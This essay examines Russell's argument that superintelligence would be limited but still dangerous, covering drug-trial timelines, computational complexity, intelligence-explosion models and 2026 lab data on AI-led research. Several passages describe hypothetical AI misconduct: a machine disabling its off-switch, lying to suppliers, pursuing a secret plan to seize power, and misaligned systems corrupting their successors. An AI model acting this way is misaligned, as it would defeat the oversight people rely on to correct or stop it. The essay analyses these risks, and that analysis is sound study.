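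Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein, TNIK, as a target for treating a disease that scars the lungs, and to design a drug against it, rentosertib. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, about 18 months passed between discovering the target and nominating a drug candidate. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* (2026) gives the usual time as three to five years. Such figures can overstate how much time AI saves. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026), critics of an earlier AI-designed compound objected that its widely quoted timeline left out the time spent developing the model.

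Insilico then tested rentosertib in people, first for safety in 78 healthy volunteers and then in 71 patients. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2026) reports that after 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. The result is encouraging, but the trial was small. The doctors wanted to know how patients would be after 12 weeks, so the trial had to last that long, and a more intelligent drug designer could not have given them the answer sooner.

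Bilodeau (2026) writes in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that developing a drug takes up to 15 years. Saving one and a half to three and a half years at the start therefore makes the whole process at most 1.3 times faster. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, no AI-discovered drug had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration as of 18 November 2026. The closest was zasocitinib, with a decision due in early 2027, though people dispute whether AI discovered it.

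Choosing better drugs to test could still matter a great deal. The tracker gives the agency's figures for how many drugs pass each phase of trials: about 70% in phase 1, 33% in phase 2 and 25 to 30% in phase 3, so only 6 or 7% pass all three. If a machine could choose only drugs that would pass, the same number of trials would yield about fifteen times as many drugs, but each would still spend two to seven years in trials. There is little sign yet that machines can identify such drugs. Bilodeau reports that AI drugs do better than others in phase 1 but may not keep that advantage, and phase 1 mainly tests whether a drug is safe, not whether it works. One candidate for the nerve disease ALS, which the company Verge Genomics identified with AI, never got past an early trial.

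Machines could shorten trials by finding much better drugs. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and small benefits are hard to detect. As a rule of thumb, a trial of a drug with twice the effect needs only a quarter as many patients. He points out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and he thinks about a year per drug is achievable. That would be far faster than 15 years, but still much too slow for the scenario with the courier.

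### What it could not compute

Limits on computation also constrain intelligence, as Russell discusses in his second chapter (pp. 36–39). He does not expect physics to keep computers weak. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated that a laptop-sized computer could in theory perform 10⁵¹ operations a second, about 10³³ times as many as the fastest supercomputer of early 2019. Russell also does not worry about Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever finish running, because the same limit seems to apply to human brains, which work well enough despite it.

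Russell takes complexity more seriously, because some problems are easy to state but appear to need a number of steps that grows exponentially with their size. One example is deciding whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbouring regions match. Russell says this might take about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps for some maps with a million regions. Lloyd's ultimate laptop would need 10²⁴² years to do that, and the universe is only about 10¹⁰ years old. Deciding what to do in the real world is also too complex to solve perfectly, so Russell expects even a machine far more capable than us to be "far from perfectly rational".

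AI systems have since proved some of these limits. Multiplying two square tables of n by n numbers takes about n³ steps by the method taught in school, and mathematicians had looked for faster methods since the 1960s. In November 2026 OpenAI's AI proved that the exponent can be lowered to 9/4 but no further, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. For large tables, doubling n therefore multiplies the work by at least about 4.8. No superintelligence will find a method that does better, though it could still buy more chips to do the work faster.

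Accepting a slightly worse answer does not always make a problem easier either. OpenAI's results in October included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson explains that this implies that, for many optimization problems, guaranteeing an approximation even slightly better than a standard technique's is as hard as guaranteeing an exact solution. However, these results concern the worst cases. A machine planning deliveries or scheduling a factory will usually face easier ones, and it only needs to do better than its competitors.

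### Materials and cooperation

Russell's machine would not be omnipotent, because it would still need materials and people's cooperation. On page 98 he considers raising everyone on Earth to a living standard that would be respectable in a rich country, which would take almost a tenfold increase in world output. He thinks AI could achieve this without revolutionary inventions, by using existing technology more effectively and on a larger scale. The last tenfold increase in output per person took from 1820 to 2010, a growth rate of about 1.2% a year. Repeating it in a decade would require growth of about 26% a year, and most of the added output would be things someone has to build.

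Land and raw materials are also limited. Russell writes on pages 101 and 102 that the population cannot grow forever and that not everyone can have a mansion in a private park. People might eventually mine the rest of the solar system, but that too would take time. Russell also notes that however much people mine, only 1% of them can be in the top 1% of anything, so no machine could make everyone happy if happiness required being in that group.

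A superintelligence would also need people's cooperation. In his discussion of climate change, Russell writes that it could compare a vast range of laws, markets, inventions and ways of engineering the climate, but would then "need to find ways to persuade us to go along with them" (page 96). Experiments have found that machines are already fairly good at persuasion, but changing the average opinion in a survey is much easier than getting two hundred governments to carry out a plan.

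This limit depends on what the machine is willing to do. Amodei lists legal requirements and people's reluctance to change their habits among the things that slow progress, and notes that an AI with good values would not want to break laws or hurt people to get around them. A machine without such scruples would need people's consent less, and could lie to those who supplied its materials. It would still have to find those materials and wait for its experiments.

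## What the limits imply for fast takeoff and for AI risk

### The intelligence explosion

A machine that has to wait for experiments on mice might still improve itself quickly, because people design AI mostly on computers. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this feedback loop an intelligence explosion. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

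In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if AI went from roughly human level to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. Russell calls this a hard takeoff and allows it to take days or weeks.

Russell finds an intelligence explosion plausible but sees no way to prove that one must occur (pp. 142–144). He compares it to a chemical explosion, in which each reaction releases enough energy to start more than one other. He also strengthens Good's argument by adding that the machine would probably choose to improve itself, since better hardware and software help with almost any objective. If an intelligence explosion happened before people could control machines only slightly more intelligent than themselves, they would have "no time left" to learn how. In 2019 he was fairly confident that people still had some time, because he thought superintelligence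 required several more major breakthroughs.

### When the improvements run out

In an endnote, Russell gives an example of an explosion that fizzles. A machine makes itself 16% more intelligent, the improved machine manages another 8%, the next one 4%, and so on. Each gain builds on the ones before, so they multiply:

1.16 × 1.08 × 1.04 × 1.02 × … ≈ 1.36

The machine never gets more than about 36% above its starting level, no matter how many rounds follow. The example assumes that intelligence fits on a single numerical scale, which Russell doubts is ever strictly true.

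Shrinking gains do not always produce a ceiling. Suppose each round raised the machine's intelligence by 16% divided by the round number, giving gains of 16%, 8%, 5.3%, 4% and so on. The machine could eventually reach any level, but it would need about 48 rounds to double its intelligence and more than a million to multiply it by ten. Whether that counted as an explosion would depend on how long each round took.

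Russell points out that strongly diminishing returns would also stop human researchers. If a superhuman machine runs out of ways to improve itself, people would have run out sooner, and nobody would build a superintelligence. This follows only if the machine has the same resources as the people. A machine that could only rewrite its own code might stall where people could still make progress by buying chips and collecting data.

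Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, built a case against Bostrom on that difference. Bostrom had proposed that

rate of improvement = effort / difficulty

If the effort a machine puts into improving itself grows in proportion to its intelligence while the difficulty of improvement stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. If the difficulty also grows in proportion to its intelligence, the two roughly cancel and its intelligence grows only linearly.

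Benthall then looked at prediction, which he considered part of almost every other ability. A machine can make its calculations more accurate until they are perfect, and faster until they reach the limit of its hardware. It can't improve its starting assumptions intelligently without evidence, and it has to interact with the outside world to get better evidence. He concluded that a machine trying to predict better would mainly need more hardware and data, both of which might become harder to get.

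Benthall conceded that this was "not a decisive argument" against an intelligence explosion. He showed that the limits exist, but not how far a given machine is from reaching them. Most real problems take too much computation to solve perfectly, so a better approximation can help a great deal. In 2017, for example, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which translated better than earlier designs after much less training computation.

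### How long one loop takes

Training runs and chip factories delay AI research, though slow biology hardly does. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses "generation time" for the time one cycle of a self-improvement loop takes, and explains that it varies greatly between loops. An AI might take seconds to redesign the software that surrounds it and gives it tools. Developing a better way to do a model's main training takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. The quickest loops improve only a small part of the system, so Ord expects them to run out of gains soon unless the slower ones advance too.

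Many earlier models left generation time out and treated improvement as continuous, often with the equation

dA/dt = k × Aʳ

Here A is the AI's capability, the left side is how fast it rises, and k and r are constants. If r is 1, capability grows exponentially. If r is greater than 1, it reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this, since modellers assume that something would interrupt the growth first. He also shows that the model reaches infinity only by ignoring how long each loop takes. Real AI systems improve in steps, and a finite number of finite steps never adds up to infinity.

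To get there anyway, the steps would have to shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI does all the work of making computers faster, and itself runs on those computers. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes half a year, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

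After four years, the computers would be infinitely fast.

Now suppose that no loop can take less than a month. After four years the computers would be only 64 times as fast as at the start. But their speed would then be doubling every month, so after five years they would be about 260,000 times as fast. A minimum loop time rules out infinite growth but still allows explosive growth. Real chips would hit physical limits, and Ord uses the example only to show how the mathematics works.

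Ord thinks progress might accelerate while machines take over from human researchers, then continue as a fast exponential once each cycle of improvement could get no shorter, and finally level off. He writes that even an optimal reasoner "would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent", for largely the same reasons that Russell gives. An intelligence explosion could also end far below that level, if improvements to silicon chips or neural networks ran out or if AI systems lacked the data to learn some skills.

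A takeoff within hours therefore looks unlikely, because the quick loops of self-improvement would have to take a machine to superintelligence without a long training run or new chips. None of Russell's limits rules out a takeoff over months or a few years, which could be fast enough to cause trouble. Ord points out that a simple tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress each year. If a safety problem still took people three years to solve, AI would make thirty years' worth of progress in that time.

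### What AI companies measured in 2026

AI did a growing share of AI research in 2026. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives that figure for August and a figure below 1% for February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Their ratings may have been too high, but a constant bias would not explain such a steep rise.

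AI can do a large share of research without making it much faster. If Claude had done its 26% of the work instantly and the rest had taken as long as before, research would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own assessment in August was in this range, with research significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast.

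Machines could save more time by choosing better experiments, as in Luuk's model. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test of this at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched a human researcher's judgement about what to do next 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The test covered single decisions, which are easier than directing a project for months.

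The research organisation METR measures the length of the tasks that AI can reliably complete alone. According to The Next Web, this length had been doubling every seven months and was now doubling about every four. Ord warns against treating this length as a measure of general intelligence. A system that never failed at METR's kind of task would have an infinite score, yet it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

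Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reported that the lab's internal capability index had risen steadily even as AI came to write most of the lab's production code. The lab's Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the lab credited this to more computing power and organisational investment.

In late November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to disagree. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. But the term here included AI that merely helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. About 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. The company also planned to spend nearly $205 billion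 on infrastructure that year, so it is hard to separate the effect of AI's help from that of more computers.

The lab's index is better evidence about pace than a remark in an interview. But a steady rate doesn't prove that AI was contributing little. If new ideas were getting harder to find, progress might have slowed without AI. Ord adds that nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion from growth rates over a limited period, because the outcome also depends on what happens later. He suggests requiring the leading labs to report their generation times.

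### Limited does not mean safe

Russell writes in his book that superintelligence "doesn't need to be infinite to be problematic" (p. 147). He is responding to some AI researchers' argument that worries about superintelligence are overblown because no physical quantity can be infinite. *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article he adapted from the book, includes this among the arguments that "hardly merit refutation".

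Russell gives a better argument on the next page, in reply to Kelly's claim that intelligence has too many dimensions for "smarter than humans" to mean anything. He says that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, yet survive only because people allow it. He was not discussing omniscience, but the example applies to it too. Humans can't forecast the weather months ahead and have to wait for the results of their experiments, but neither weakness has protected the chimpanzees. This shows that one species can dominate another without being omniscient. It doesn't show that machines will probably dominate us, because chimpanzees did not build humans, choose their objectives or control their electricity supply.

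The limits do weaken stories in which everything has to go right. If a secret plan to seize power has a hundred steps, and the machine gets each one right 99% of the time, the whole plan works only about 37% of the time. The machine would need nearly perfect foresight, or new technology that worked on the first attempt, like the proteins in the scenario Kelly mocked.

The limits do much less to weaken the argument that a machine could gain a lasting advantage over people. Suppose a machine and its human opponents meet in 101 separate contests over money, laws and public opinion, and the machine has a 60% chance of winning each. It has about a 98% chance of winning a majority, even though it will probably lose around forty. This assumes that no single defeat is fatal to the machine and that people don't change the rules after losing a few times. People who want to stay in control should try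 to keep both assumptions false, for example by making sure they can still shut the machine down.

In most of Russell's own examples, the machine needs little foresight. On page 139 he imagines a machine that is supposed to reduce energy use and gradually persuades people to have fewer children. It needs only daily contact with people and some influence over them, not new technology. On page 141 he argues that a machine sent to fetch coffee would disable its off-switch, since "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". That machine has to foresee only one obvious obstacle, which is that someone might switch it off.

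AI systems could also gain an advantage from their numbers. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, calculates that a thousand human-level systems multiplying tenfold every year would number 100 million after five years, according to a Chinese news article, 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026). If they shared their knowledge and thought a hundred times faster than people, they would together amount to a superintelligence, even if no single one was more intelligent than a person.

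Self-improvement could go wrong even if no AI plans to take over. The Decoder describes an Anthropic scenario in which AI systems design their own successors. In that scenario, rare cases of misalignment, where an AI pursues something other than what people intended, become more frequent and less understood until people lose control. Ord adds that a single misaligned system could deliberately corrupt all later ones. Faster progress would also widen the gap between a leading AI system and a rival a few months behind.

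### "Our every move"

Russell sometimes ignores the limits he describes. On page 90, six pages before he warns against imagining that a superintelligence would be omniscient, he writes that in a conflict with machines we would find "that our every move has been anticipated and blocked", as the chess champion Garry Kasparov and the Go champion Lee Sedol did. On page 142 he again expects the machine to "anticipate and defeat our every move".

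Board games are a poor guide to the real world, because both players see the whole board and a program can simulate the consequences of a move exactly. Even so, Kasparov won one of his six games against the computer Deep Blue in 1997, and Lee won one of five against AlphaGo in 2016. Russell's argument needs only a weaker claim that he makes on the same page, that machines able to look further ahead and use more information would make better decisions. People could still occasionally surprise such a machine, so backups and independent checks would be worth having, whereas an omniscient opponent would already have planned around them.

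The economist Robin Hanson questioned whether a machine would get a lasting advantage. In his 2020 review, *Russell's Human Compatible*, he suggested that future AI might consist of many small services, none acting on a global scale. He added that if nearly everyone had a capable robot, the robots would catch each other cheating. Hanson thought it was too early to do much about the danger, and compared Russell's warning to one about nuclear weapons in the year 1500.

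Rivals are a better reason for calm than a machine's inability to know the future, because they could keep any one machine from getting too far ahead. They would offer less protection if one company gained a long lead, or if most of the robots were copies of one model with the same faults. Hanson's advice to wait for concrete designs is out of date, because by 2026 AI companies had general-purpose systems that wrote most of the companies' code, and researchers could study how those systems failed.

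### The "magic AI" caricature

Critics sometimes accuse people who worry about AI of believing in magic, and some discussions deserve the criticism. Ord observes that writers on self-improvement sometimes assume, without saying so, that an intelligence explosion would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself, and then model the result as omniscient or perfectly rational. His observation is better evidence than Roko's basilisk that people make the mistake Russell describes.

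People can expect a fast takeoff without believing that the resulting machine would know everything. In his introduction to a sceptical guest essay, Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the blogger Noah Smith writes that the expectation of a fast takeoff is widespread among AI researchers, entrepreneurs and safety advocates. They may be wrong about the speed.

The accusation also lets critics dismiss too much. Benthall concluded from his argument about prediction that people worried about AI's future should focus on other issues, such as data policy. But a machine could become dangerous through human research, more chips and more data, without an intelligence explosion.

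The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that AI could transform society but expect this to take decades, as it did with electricity, because organisations and laws change slowly and people need real experience to learn to use AI safely in high-stakes work. They distinguish intelligence from power, and want people to limit the power they give machines through restricted access, monitoring and automatic shutdowns.

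Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Bots tied with professional forecasters in summer 2026, which is consistent with the forecasting prediction, although the bots had been far behind a year earlier. The persuasion experiments don't settle the prediction about persuasion, because someone who changes their mind about a political issue isn't necessarily acting against their own interests.

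Their argument about slow adoption is weakest for AI research itself. An AI company can use a new model on the day it finishes training, without waiting for hospitals or courts to accept it. Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which had published the rapid self-improvement scenario *AI 2027*, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people were already adopting AI unusually quickly, even in professions such as medicine.

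Later in 2025, members of the two camps published a list of points they agreed on. They expected AI to remain a normal technology until much more general systems arrived, but accepted that such systems would not be normal if companies deployed them within the next few years. Much of their remaining disagreement is about when such systems will arrive, and Russell's limits cannot settle that question.
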